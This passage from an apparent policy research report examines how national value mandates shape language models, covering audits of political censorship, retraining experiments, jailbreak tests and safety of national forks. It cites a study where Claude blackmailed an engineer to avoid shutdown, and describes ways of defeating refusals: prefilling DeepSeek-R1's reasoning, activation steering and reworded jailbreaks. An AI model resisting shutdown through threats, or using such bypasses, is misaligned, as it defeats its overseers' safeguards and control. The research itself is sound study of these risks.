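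The Chinese and American models differed much more clearly in their opinions than in their refusals. DeepSeek-V3.2 sided with the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its opinions about China, and DeepSeek-R1 in 84 percent of its 56. Grok 4 Fast did so in 2 percent of its 60, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3 percent of its 31.

The results for American models make it harder to attribute a Chinese model's refusals to Chinese law. Thai law doesn't require an American company to refuse an Australian's request for a limerick about the Thai king, so Gemini must have learned to refuse for some other reason. Its training text may have contained many warnings about the law, or its safety training may have taught it to avoid anything that could get someone arrested. A Chinese model could have picked up some of its caution in the same way. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an article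 in Fortune, discusses the Board's report and a Nature study on state media in training data. Neither the report nor the study shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American models.

### Why audits cannot identify the stage or the law

The same refusal can come from pretraining, post-training, a standing instruction or a filter, and auditors can rule out only some of these. The Oversight Board avoided the filters in DeepSeek's own app by reaching the models through Google's cloud service, and it turned off that service's optional filters. The refusals therefore probably came from the weights, though either pretraining or post-training could have produced them. Liu and colleagues used the developers' default settings and counted platform blocks as refusals, so their figures may combine the effects of weights and filters.

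*It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) attributes geopolitical bias to post-training and finds that the language of the prompt amplifies it. To test whether post-training causes the bias, researchers need to change one stage of training and keep the others fixed, which an audit of finished models doesn't do.

The Oversight Board warns that models' explanations of their answers are unreliable even when they sound confident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it couldn't make flyers against any political leader, but it made them against Trump and King Charles.

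Showing that a law was responsible is harder still, and even the experiment with place names, which compares each model with itself, can't do it.

Official documents provide better evidence of the regulator's role. Pan and Xu cite a report by China's internet regulator on its 2025 campaign against AI misuse. According to the report, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, while 360 and another company improved their systems for blocking politically sensitive content. This is direct evidence that official pressure affected both training data and filters. But the campaign can't explain why BaiChuan refused 60 percent of Pan and Xu's questions, because they had tested it two years before.

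Nobody appears to have compared the companies' answers before and after that campaign. An auditor could do so using Chinese developers that the regulator did not target as a comparison group. If only the targeted companies' models became more restrictive, the campaign would be the most likely cause. An auditor could also compare two national versions of one model, such as OpenAI's planned version for the United Arab Emirates and ordinary ChatGPT. The audits described here compare different companies' models, so they can't show that value mandates are splitting any single model into national versions.

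## Experiments on changing a model's values at each stage

Researchers who have a model's weights can change one stage of its training and see how its answers change, whereas auditors compare finished models. These experiments help show which stages a developer has to change to satisfy a mandate, and so whether a country needs its own weights.

### Further pretraining on Chinese state media

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested how including a government's own media in the pretraining text affects a model. They took Meta's Llama 2 13b, which had been trained on very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. They trained one version on newspaper articles that the government had scripted, and another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and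 length. They trained a third on ordinary Chinese web pages.

They then gave every version the same general fine-tuning in English, so that it could answer questions, and asked it 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra pretraining had no effect, GPT-4o would choose the retrained model's answer about half the time. After only 6,400 scripted articles, it chose that answer almost 80 percent of the time when the questions were in Chinese. Unscripted state news had a smaller effect, and ordinary web pages had the smallest.

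The 80 percent figure measures only how often the answers shifted, but some shifted a long way. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 web pages both answered yes. The version trained on unscripted state news answered no and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese and weaker in traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which share some characters or word fragments with it. The answers in English changed too. So a developer that retrains a model this way for one country can't assume the change will stay within that country's language.

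Waight and colleagues present the result as a plausible mechanism, not a measurement of what happens in commercial training. They trained their model on the state media last, and text used late in training probably has more influence. They also trained only a small set of additional weights. But a government that wants its own version could also fork someone else's model by continuing its pretraining. The experiment shows that this can give the fork a government's outlook without anyone training a new model.

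The same kind of text is already in the data that developers use. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text, 3.1 million documents (1.64 percent) closely matched state-coordinated articles. That is about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other sites repost the articles. Blocking official websites would therefore miss most of this text, so a developer that wants to keep state media out must check documents for passages that match it.

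### Two audits of commercial models

Waight and colleagues couldn't change the training data of commercial models, so they looked for signs of the same influence. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers to hide which language each came from. Nine research assistants chose from each pair the answer more favourable to the government or leader. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance. When AI judges repeated the comparison on more models, the figure for China ranged from 69 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88 percent for the larger Claude Opus.

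The second audit used real people's questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT logs and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

State media may not be the whole reason, because people writing in Chinese might describe China more warmly than people writing in English even without a propaganda department. Across 37 other countries, the models' answers in the national language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This supports the state media explanation, though it is only a correlation.

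Having a developer under Chinese rules changes a model's answers much more than the language of the question does. DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99 percent of the prompts, in Chinese and in English. The two models differ at every stage, so this comparison can't separate the effect of R1's pretraining text from the effect of what DeepSeek did afterwards.

### What safety training hides

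Post-training can stop a model from expressing a view without removing the view. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, put 864 survey questions to 26 models and compared the answers with those of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They scored each answer by its distance from the national average:

score = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (highest option − lowest option)

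A score of 1 is a perfect match. The researchers focused mainly on 29 questions about subjects that Western safety training often treats as risky, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

One of the models, OLMo-32B, is available in a version from each stage of post-training. It refused 9 percent of the sensitive questions after learning from sample answers, 19 percent after learning which of two answers people prefer, and 36 percent after a final round of reinforcement learning. Its accuracy score on the questions it did answer rose from 0.60 after the first stage to 0.67 after the second, and stayed there after the third.

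Zahraei and colleagues also estimated how the models would have answered if they had not refused. When a model begins a refusal, it still assigns some probability to starting its reply with "1", "2" or another of the survey's options. The researchers rescaled these probabilities to add up to one and used them to calculate the average answer. The estimated answers scored 0.718, slightly better than the 0.690 for the answers the models gave.

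The difference is small, and the average gap did not appear when they widened the test from 29 questions to 222. The evidence that the knowledge survives at all is stronger. They could move the refusal rate anywhere from 0 to 100 percent by strengthening or weakening a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. When they removed the pattern, the model gave the answer its probabilities had indicated.

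On nine of the 29 questions, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily, but their answers were far from local opinion. Since there was no refusal to remove, Zahraei and colleagues expect that only training on data from the region would help. A government may therefore need a fork if it wants a chatbot to reflect its citizens' views on women's roles, but may only need to remove a refusal if it wants the chatbot to discuss homosexuality as they do. Many governments would want neither change, since public opinion and official values can differ.

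### When trained values carry over to new situations

Developers also use post-training to teach a model values, but the model doesn't always apply them in situations outside the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes tests using fictional scenarios in which a Claude model could do something clearly wrong to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 percent of the time. Training it on examples of good behavior in about 10,000 similar scenarios only reduced this to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

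The researchers next trained a model on conversations in which the user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice. These conversations were quite unlike the test, but training on 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of them worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did better in a separate, broader check of its behaviour. Another experiment cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent by training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act.

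If officials enforce a mandate with a test, such as Russia's planned values check, a developer might be able to pass by training its model only on the published tasks. To change the model's general outlook, the developer would do better to train it on the reasons for the values and on many different situations. However, Anthropic was reinforcing values that Claude had mostly learned already. A state whose values conflict with a model's earlier training might find them harder to instil.

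Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model learned facts about the constitution more reliably from documents than from the same content in question-and-answer form. They suspect that fine-tuning a model to recite new facts in conversation may also teach it to make things up. A developer that has to teach a model an official account of history might therefore get better results from articles and textbooks than from sample chats.

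### Telling a model which country it serves

Giving a model a standing instruction takes far fewer resources than any of this. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) instructed eight models to adopt the culture of one of six countries. Each model completed a 24-question survey 50 times for each country, and 50 times with no country named. The survey places a culture on six scales, including acceptance of hierarchy and discomfort with uncertainty. For each model, they added up the gaps between the model's position and the country's measured position on all six scales. The table shows how the instruction changed the total gap across the eight models.

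| Country in the instruction | Change in distance from the country's real values |
|---|---|
| India | −22% |
| Japan | −19% |
| China | −17% |
| United States | −13% |
| Iran | +4% |
| France | +14% |

When told to answer as a French person would, every model was closer to the United States than to France. Llama 3.1 moved away from the named country in five of six cases. None of the models got close to China, including DeepSeek's two, which began more than 40 points away on the average scale. DeepSeek's models follow the Chinese government's line on Taiwan but don't answer like Chinese people on job security or free time, so a model can evidently satisfy a political mandate without sharing the country's culture.

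*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming a country in the prompt moved models' answers closer to that country's, but that some models remained hard to align with some countries even after software had optimised the prompt. Fine-tuning on survey answers works well on familiar questions but less well on new ones, according to earlier research cited in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026).

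The wording of the instruction also matters. On sensitive questions, Zahraei and colleagues found that asking a model how an average person from the country would respond improved accuracy 2.6 times as much as telling it to imagine being one. The answers moved closer to the national average, but they became too uniform and matched the real spread of opinion less well, so a user would learn the typical Egyptian view but hear less about how Egyptians disagree.

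Asking in the local language made the answers less accurate in nearly every model. In Arabic, the models gave identical answers for all 14 Arab countries on 66.5 percent of the questions, compared with 46.5 percent in English. The figure was only 22.6 percent for the Saudi model ALLaM-7B, which suggests that training on more Arabic text helps a model learn the differences between Arab countries. Naming the country in an instruction can't supply that knowledge if the model never acquired it.

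### Where Chinese models keep their restrictions

Researchers can run the opposite experiment on Chinese models by looking for national restrictions and trying to remove them. Naseh and colleagues had already found restrictions in the weights of DeepSeek-R1. They collected 10,030 prompts that R1 blocked but three American models did not classify as harmful, and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model used in R1's training. V3 blocked 13.4 percent of them. This suggests that much of R1's censorship came from later training, although the comparison exaggerates the difference because they chose only prompts that R1 had blocked.

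*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides similar evidence for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Researchers adjusted the pretrained model until its internal activity matched that of the finished model on harmless prompts. The two then matched on every subject except sensitive Chinese politics. The same method found no such gap in Llama 2. Alibaba therefore probably added the restrictions in post-training, though a difference in internal activity doesn't show what either model would have answered. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a more precise search that found an internal feature linked to agreement with the Chinese government in both R1 and Qwen3.

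Companies also add filters to the service. Qwen3 Max returned error messages for some prompts about Taiwan, which *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets as evidence of a server filter that blocks the prompt before it reaches the model. American companies use such filters too, and Noels and colleagues attribute the high refusal rate of Google's Gemini app to them.

### How few examples it takes to add a restriction

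Naseh and colleagues also installed a restriction themselves by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning problems mixed with a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers, the model censored 95.5 percent of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly fell.

The model censored 82 percent of the new questions when the examples were ten of R1's official-sounding answers, and 98.5 percent when they were ten copies of one stock refusal. Apparently, a developer can teach a model to refuse more easily than to take a position.

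But the restriction spread to other Chinese subjects, and the model more often skipped its written reasoning on unrelated science questions. R1's own restrictions also vary by language. When Naseh and colleagues translated the blocked prompts, R1 censored 99.6 percent in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. A regulator that tests a fork only in the national language could miss gaps in minority languages.

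### What retraining R1 changed

R1's restrictions hide information the model still contains, much as safety training did in the Middle Eastern study. Because R1 skips its written reasoning on censored subjects, Naseh and colleagues began that reasoning for it with "Okay, the user is asking", repeating the phrase if necessary. R1 then gave full answers to 97.9 percent of the prompts it had blocked, with no change to its weights.

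Other researchers have adjusted a model's internal activity while it runs. *Refusal Steering* (2025) used this method to reduce political refusals in a larger Qwen model, which kept 99 percent of its safety performance on one test of dangerous requests. The method needs no retraining, but only someone who runs the weights can use it.

The American company Perplexity removed the restrictions by retraining R1. It identified about 300 censored topics, wrote 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and fine-tuned the model on these to produce a fork called R1 1776. Naseh and colleagues tested the fork on all 10,030 prompts and found no censored answers.

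But the new answers were often less accurate than what R1 itself could produce. Two OpenAI models compared R1 1776's answers with those R1 gave after the reasoning trick. GPT-4.1 judged R1's answer more accurate 58 percent of the time, and o3 did so 62.5 percent. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. These comparisons don't show how often either model was wrong, but Perplexity's experience suggests that a government making its own fork would find it easier to get the model to talk about a subject than to get every detail right.

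### Whether forks inherit restrictions

DeepSeek made six smaller models by fine-tuning versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 samples from R1, which is censored. When Naseh and colleagues gave these models the 10,030 prompts, none censored more than 0.3 percent of them. This is evidence against the claim in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* that R1's censorship carries over to such models.

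A handful of censored answers was enough to install a restriction in the Taiwan experiment, so DeepSeek's training samples probably contained very few such answers. A fork therefore seems to inherit a teacher's restrictions mainly if its maker includes them in the training examples.

Inheritance from the base model's weights is harder to rule out. The four forks of Qwen censored about as little as the two forks of Llama, so this test showed hardly any effect from Qwen's weights. But the test measured refusals and stock patriotic answers, and would have missed a milder slant. In Ozerov's audit, some of Qwen's original positions reappeared in forks that usually avoided them. The six Qwen and Llama forks did not include Singapore's SEA-LION or Yandex's Alice, both of which are built on Qwen.

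Singapore or Yandex could check this by asking their fork and the original Qwen the same questions about China. If the fork's developers never trained it on Chinese politics, any restriction that both models share most likely came from Alibaba. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash still complied with only 18 percent of requests involving claims critical of China, compared with 96 percent of harmless requests.

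### How deep a change each mandate needs

The table applies these results to four kinds of mandate.

| What the state requires | Overlay | Fork | Separate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence on banned topics | Enough on a service the company controls | Needed if people can download the weights, or if officials test without filters | Needed only to keep the facts out of the model |
| A certain tone | Usually enough | Useful for a dialect the model speaks badly | Not needed |
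| An official account of certain facts | Enough for questions the company can foresee | Better for a large body of history | Probably not needed |
| A general outlook | Moves answers part of the way, and sometimes the wrong way | Probably needed | Untested |

**Banned topics** are the easiest requirement to handle at any stage, because a filter can block them and ten examples can train the model to refuse. But R1 still contained the information it refused to give, and a simple trick extracted it. To guarantee that even a determined user couldn't get a model to describe a massacre, a state would have to keep the event out of the pretraining text, because modifying an existing model can't provide that guarantee.

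None of these experiments tests tone separately, so the best evidence comes from xAI's Grok, where a few sentences of standing instructions changed the chatbot's tone worldwide.

An overlay works well for an *official account* when the list of facts is short. The app can also look up the government's text on a subject and pass it to the model with the user's question. The overlay fails when a user raises the subject in a way nobody anticipated, because the model then answers from what it learned in training. Further pretraining covers more of those questions, as the answers about Chinese autocracy suggest, but it also affects the model's answers in other languages.

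A *general outlook* is the hardest to give a model by instruction, as the results for France and Iran show. Waight and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that a fork can change a model's outlook more than an instruction can, although they measured favourability towards one government, while Luther and Brown measured everyday values. None of these studies compared an instruction with further training for the same country, using the same model and the same questions. That experiment would cost little and would show how much a government gains by insisting on a fork.

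No comparable test exists for separate training. Waight and colleagues wanted to train many models from scratch on different mixtures of text, but found it too expensive. In the earlier audit, Silma, the Saudi fork of an American model, gave answers much like those of the separately trained Jais, so training from scratch may change a model's values little more than adapting an existing model does. The clearest reasons to train separately are China's limits on pretraining data and Russia's conditions for sovereign models, since a developer can't meet either by changing how a finished model answers.

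## Safety tests of nationally adapted models

A national model may help someone break into a bank's computers or grow a dangerous virus. Developers try to prevent this with *safeguards*, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Retraining a model for one country can weaken those safeguards even when nobody intends it, and a test of values like the one Russia plans might not detect this.

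### What national models know about their own countries

Chae and colleagues tested the cultural knowledge and safety of national models. They asked ten models 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages (English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian). Many of the questions came from citizenship tests and school exams. They then gave eight of the models harmful requests that software had reworded to get past the safeguards, and counted how often each model complied. The table gives the results in percent.

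| Model | How its developer made it | Score in its home language | GPT-4o's score in that language | Harmful answers to reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperClovaX (South Korea) | Trained separately | 71.7 | 87.6 | Not tested |
| Exaone3-7.8B (South Korea) | Trained separately | 44.8 | 87.6 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2-72B (China) | Trained separately | 85.3 | 81.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2-7B (China) | Trained separately | 85.3 | 81.7 | 32.3 |
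| Mistral-123B (France) | Trained separately | 95.2 | 98.1 | 56.8 |
| Ministral-8B (France) | Trained separately | 86.7 | 98.1 | 73.6 |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B (Thailand) | Fork of Llama 3 | 45.8 | 72.7 | 34.0 |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B (Sweden, tested in Norwegian) | Fork of Llama 3 | 61.4 | 95.1 | 70.8 |
| Llama3-8B (United States) | Base of both forks | 97.0 | 100.0 | 15.6 |

These models date from 2024, so their scores say little about today's models. The comparison between the forks and their base is still useful.

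Only the Chinese models beat GPT-4o in their home language. They led by less than four points on questions from C-Eval, a public benchmark that Alibaba uses to evaluate Qwen. HyperClovaX trailed GPT-4o by 16 points in Korean but beat Mistral-123B and Qwen2-72B by more than 14, so training mainly on Korean text probably helped.

The forks scored no higher on questions about their own countries than Llama 3, the American model they are based on. Llama 3 scored 47.1 percent on the Thai questions and 62.4 percent on the Norwegian ones, in each case about a point more than that country's fork.

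Native speakers also rated the models' longer answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. In Thai, the fork scored higher than Llama on fluency (3.0 against 1.0) but lower on cultural fit (3.0 against 3.5). In Norwegian, the Nordic fork scored lower than Llama on both measures. There were only 15 raters across all six languages, so small differences mean little. Even the separately trained models made basic mistakes. Both Korean ones told guests to wear traditional dress to a Korean wedding, though guests normally wear ordinary formal clothes.

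Retraining can do better than this. Drayson's 2026 Welsh fork, for example, answered more questions in Welsh correctly than its American base did.

### How often national models give harmful answers

The safety test used ten harmful requests, two each on crime, exploitation, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. The software produced 75 versions of each, or 750 attempts per model. The Thai fork gave harmful answers about twice as often as Llama, and the Nordic fork four and a half times as often. Before any rewording, Llama complied with none of the ten requests, the Thai fork with one and the Nordic fork with five.

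Separate training did not guarantee safety. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers more often than either fork, and the larger Qwen did so almost twice as often as the smaller one. A model's size, its nationality, and whether it was forked or trained separately are therefore all poor guides to how well it resists harmful requests.

The differences between models are less certain than they would be with 750 independent requests, because the 750 attempts are variations on the same ten. Two of the ten are for an argument defending colonialism or slavery, which a history teacher might set as an exercise. Chae and colleagues used only one automated method and acknowledge that others might change the ranking. The requests they published are in English, so the results may not apply to people who use the forks in Thai or Swedish.

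The test also doesn't show that retraining removed Llama's safeguards. Meta publishes Llama 3 both before and after safety training, and a developer that starts from the earlier version has to add its own safeguards. Chae and colleagues found no safety measures documented in the publications on the Thai and Nordic models, so weak safety training may explain the results just as well as the loss of Llama's safeguards.

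### Government tests of Chinese models

Most of the newer public tests concern Chinese models. The tests matter to other countries because several national programmes build on Qwen and others may choose DeepSeek or Kimi.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, evaluated three DeepSeek models in 2025. The most secure of them, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request to get past safeguards. The American models used for comparison complied with 8 percent. NIST also reported that *agents* built on R1-0528, which carry out tasks with other software, were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. In simulations, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

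Later results are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that called for working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but many more than American ones. CAISI also tried 31 publicly known attacks on agents based on the model, and none hijacked them.

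CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers get and the Chinese models without additional filters, as someone would run them at home. The results fairly compare the protection around each product, but they are a poor measure of differences in training because some of the American advantage comes from filters.

In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, though the testers had turned off those models' filters to measure what they could do. According to Just Security, Kimi K3 was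 the first Chinese model to receive its own assessment from the British institute, so few earlier results are available for comparison.

Anthropic tested Z.ai's next model in September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same attacks never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai and has argued for limiting access to advanced cyber capabilities. But the finding is consistent with the government tests, which also found that Chinese models would help develop attacks.

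The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that anyone could strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cited press reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in September and October used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals can use these models, but not that Chinese political requirements caused DeepSeek's safeguards to fail.

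None of these tests can show that a value mandate caused weak safeguards. China's standard has no risk category specifically for help with hacking, so a developer might have focused on political refusals and neglected other dangers. But it might equally have spent less on safety because it was a smaller company in a hurry. Ministral-8B, whose French developer did not have to satisfy Chinese censors, did badly in the test by Chae and colleagues.

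### Why harmless retraining can weaken safeguards

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* showed in 2023 that even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0.3 to about 16 percent.

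Fine-tuning rewards a model only for imitating its new examples. Training software tries to reduce a number called the *loss*:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is the answer the developer wants, p is the probability the model gives to that answer, and N is the number of examples. If all the examples are about Thai food and Thai law, the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to a request for a bomb recipe. Training can therefore alter the weights that produce refusals without increasing the loss. Most instruction data also consists of questions followed by helpful answers, so the model is trained extensively to comply and not at all to refuse.

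Safety training may also be shallow. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that it mainly affects the first few words of a reply. A model that begins with an apology usually goes on to refuse, but one that begins by agreeing often goes on to help. The researchers also found that ordinary fine-tuning changes the probabilities of those first words more than those of later words, which would explain why a little retraining can weaken a model's safety so much.

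A national fork may be at greater risk of losing safety than the models in these experiments, because its developer often continues pretraining on large amounts of local text before any fine-tuning, which can change the weights more. The makers of the Thai and Nordic models did this. But the loss of safety isn't always large. The Thai fork gave far fewer harmful answers than the Nordic one, although both came from Llama 3.

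### Methods that preserve safeguards

The simplest remedy is to include refusals in the new training data. The training software then minimises two losses together:

L = L(national examples) + λ · L(safety examples)

λ sets how much weight safety gets. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi and colleagues added a few hundred safety examples, about 3 percent of the training data, and made models considerably safer without noticeably reducing their abilities. When they added too many, the models refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A developer in Thailand would therefore need to test its fork with both dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, preferably in Thai.

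Qi, Panda and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning could change the first few words of a reply. Models trained this way kept more of their safeguards and still learned the new task. This suits a national version because most of what it has to learn, such as better Thai or the contents of local laws, affects the whole reply, not just the first few words.

Another method transfers safety training from the original model to the fork. Huang and colleagues proposed it in *Chat Vector* (2023) for adapting models to new languages. They used two versions of the same model, one before and one after its developer taught it to chat and behave safely, and subtracted one set of weights from the other. They then added the difference to the version they had adapted to the new language:

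W(fork) = W(adapted) + [W(chat) − W(pretrained)]

The method takes almost no computation, and in the researchers' tests it gave the adapted models conversational ability and reduced their toxic output. It works only if all the versions have the same dimensions, the two sets of changes don't interfere with each other, and the original developer publishes both its base and chat models, as Meta did with Llama.

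The *Refusal Steering* test on a Qwen model suggests that political restrictions can be at least partly separated from safeguards. A fork's developer may therefore be able to remove one government's restrictions without making the model more dangerous. But the test covered only one model, so the developer would have to test its own fork.

The vendor of a vendor-held fork can repeat its own safety training on the fork and run the same tests as on the global model, as OpenAI can with a version for the United Arab Emirates. The maker of an independent fork usually has neither the original safety data nor the original tests. None of the tests described above measures this advantage. The vendor still has to do the work for every version, and to save money it may decide that a small change doesn't need a full test.

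### When narrow training changes a model's wider behaviour

Retraining can also teach a model bad behaviour that is absent from its training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The term *emergent misalignment* now refers to this spread from a narrow bad habit to much wider misbehaviour.

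False information can have the same effect. Later in 2025, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reported that training on bad medical, financial or sports advice produced misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. This is relevant to mandates that require a model to state falsehoods, because a developer that trains a fork to deny a famine or a massacre is also teaching it to mislead users.

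But political training differs from training on bad medical advice in ways that might prevent misalignment from spreading. In one of Betley and colleagues' control experiments, the user asked for the same insecure code for a security class, and the model trained on those examples didn't become misaligned. The intentions that the examples implied the assistant had evidently mattered more than the code. A fork trained to present its answers as the government's position, or to say openly that the law prevents it from answering, might therefore be less likely to generalise badly than one trained to present a falsehood as fact. In Anthropic's experiments on training Claude, the reasons given in examples also affected how far the behaviour spread.

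This would be a practical argument for OpenAI's promise to tell users about omissions, but nobody appears to have tested it on political material. A researcher could train three copies of a model to handle the same banned subject differently. The first would refuse and cite the law, the second would attribute the official account to the government, and the third would state that account as fact. Asking all three the same unrelated questions would show whether the wording of a mandate affects a model's general honesty.

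*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its normal behaviour. A developer might be able to repair a nationally adapted model the same way, but the repair could also weaken the official account the state wanted the model to give.

### Whether political restrictions damage other work

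The most direct evidence of harm outside politics comes from a coding test. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19 percent of cases when the request contained no politically sensitive terms. When CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 percent. R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so the results can't have come from filters in DeepSeek's app.

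An engineer in Lhasa who asked R1 for help could therefore get worse software without warning. This may be more serious than a refusal, after which the engineer would at least know to look elsewhere.

The cause is unclear. CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained R1 to write bad code on purpose, and suggested that emergent misalignment from political training might explain the bad code. But CrowdStrike tried many phrases, and the largest of many measured effects tends to overstate the true effect. The mention of Tibet could also have worsened the code because it was irrelevant to the task, or because R1 associated it with lower-quality code in its training data.

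Tests on R1 1776, Perplexity's uncensored fork of R1, could check the political explanation. If R1's restrictions caused the weaker code, the effect should shrink or disappear in the fork. If the fork still wrote worse code for Tibet, something else would more likely be the cause.

Other evidence suggests that side effects are limited. The small Qwen model that Naseh and colleagues trained to censor questions about Taiwan remained about as good at mathematics and science as before. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2, whose developer is subject to Chinese rules, scored 97.8 percent on a set of mathematics competition problems, compared with 95.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 98.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Political restrictions evidently don't prevent a model from being very good at mathematics. GLM-5.2 might have done better without them, but by no more than 2.2 percentage points on this test.

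Mathematics problems are a poor test of honesty, however, because they create little incentive to mislead. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, comes somewhat closer to testing it. It found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was less capable of covert manipulation than its predecessor, and that its attempts were easier to spot. But the model was more likely than the others in the study to try to persuade people on harmful topics. Chinese rules can't fully explain that difference, because two of the other models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, were also Chinese.

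The evidence so far gives developers a good reason to test models on ordinary tasks that mention a sensitive place or group. Most programming and mathematics benchmarks don't mention any, so they would have missed the flaws that CrowdStrike reported. The evidence doesn't yet establish that training a model to conceal political facts makes it dishonest in general.

### Safeguards in different languages

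An overlay doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't cause the losses that retraining can. But it keeps any weaknesses the shared model has in the country's language. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training text as in those with plenty. Developers had done most of their safety training in English, and the refusals carried over only partly to other languages.

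The safety gap between English and other languages has apparently narrowed. In 2025, a group of government AI safety institutes, led by Singapore's, tested two models in ten languages and found that their safeguards were only slightly weaker outside English on average. But an average can hide a serious problem in one language, and small languages get the least testing.

Political restrictions can be weaker in English, the language in which safeguards usually work best. CAISI measured 26 percent agreement with party talking points when it questioned Kimi K2 Thinking in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. The restrictions were strongest in the language that matters most to the Chinese regulator. A country that adopts a foreign model may use neither Chinese nor English. Its users might encounter few of the political restrictions, but they might also be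 less well protected from dangerous answers.

A national programme can help fix this without building its own model. Local experts could write dangerous and harmless requests in their language, which the vendor could use to improve the shared model's safeguards. Speakers of the language in other countries would benefit too.

### How reliable filters are

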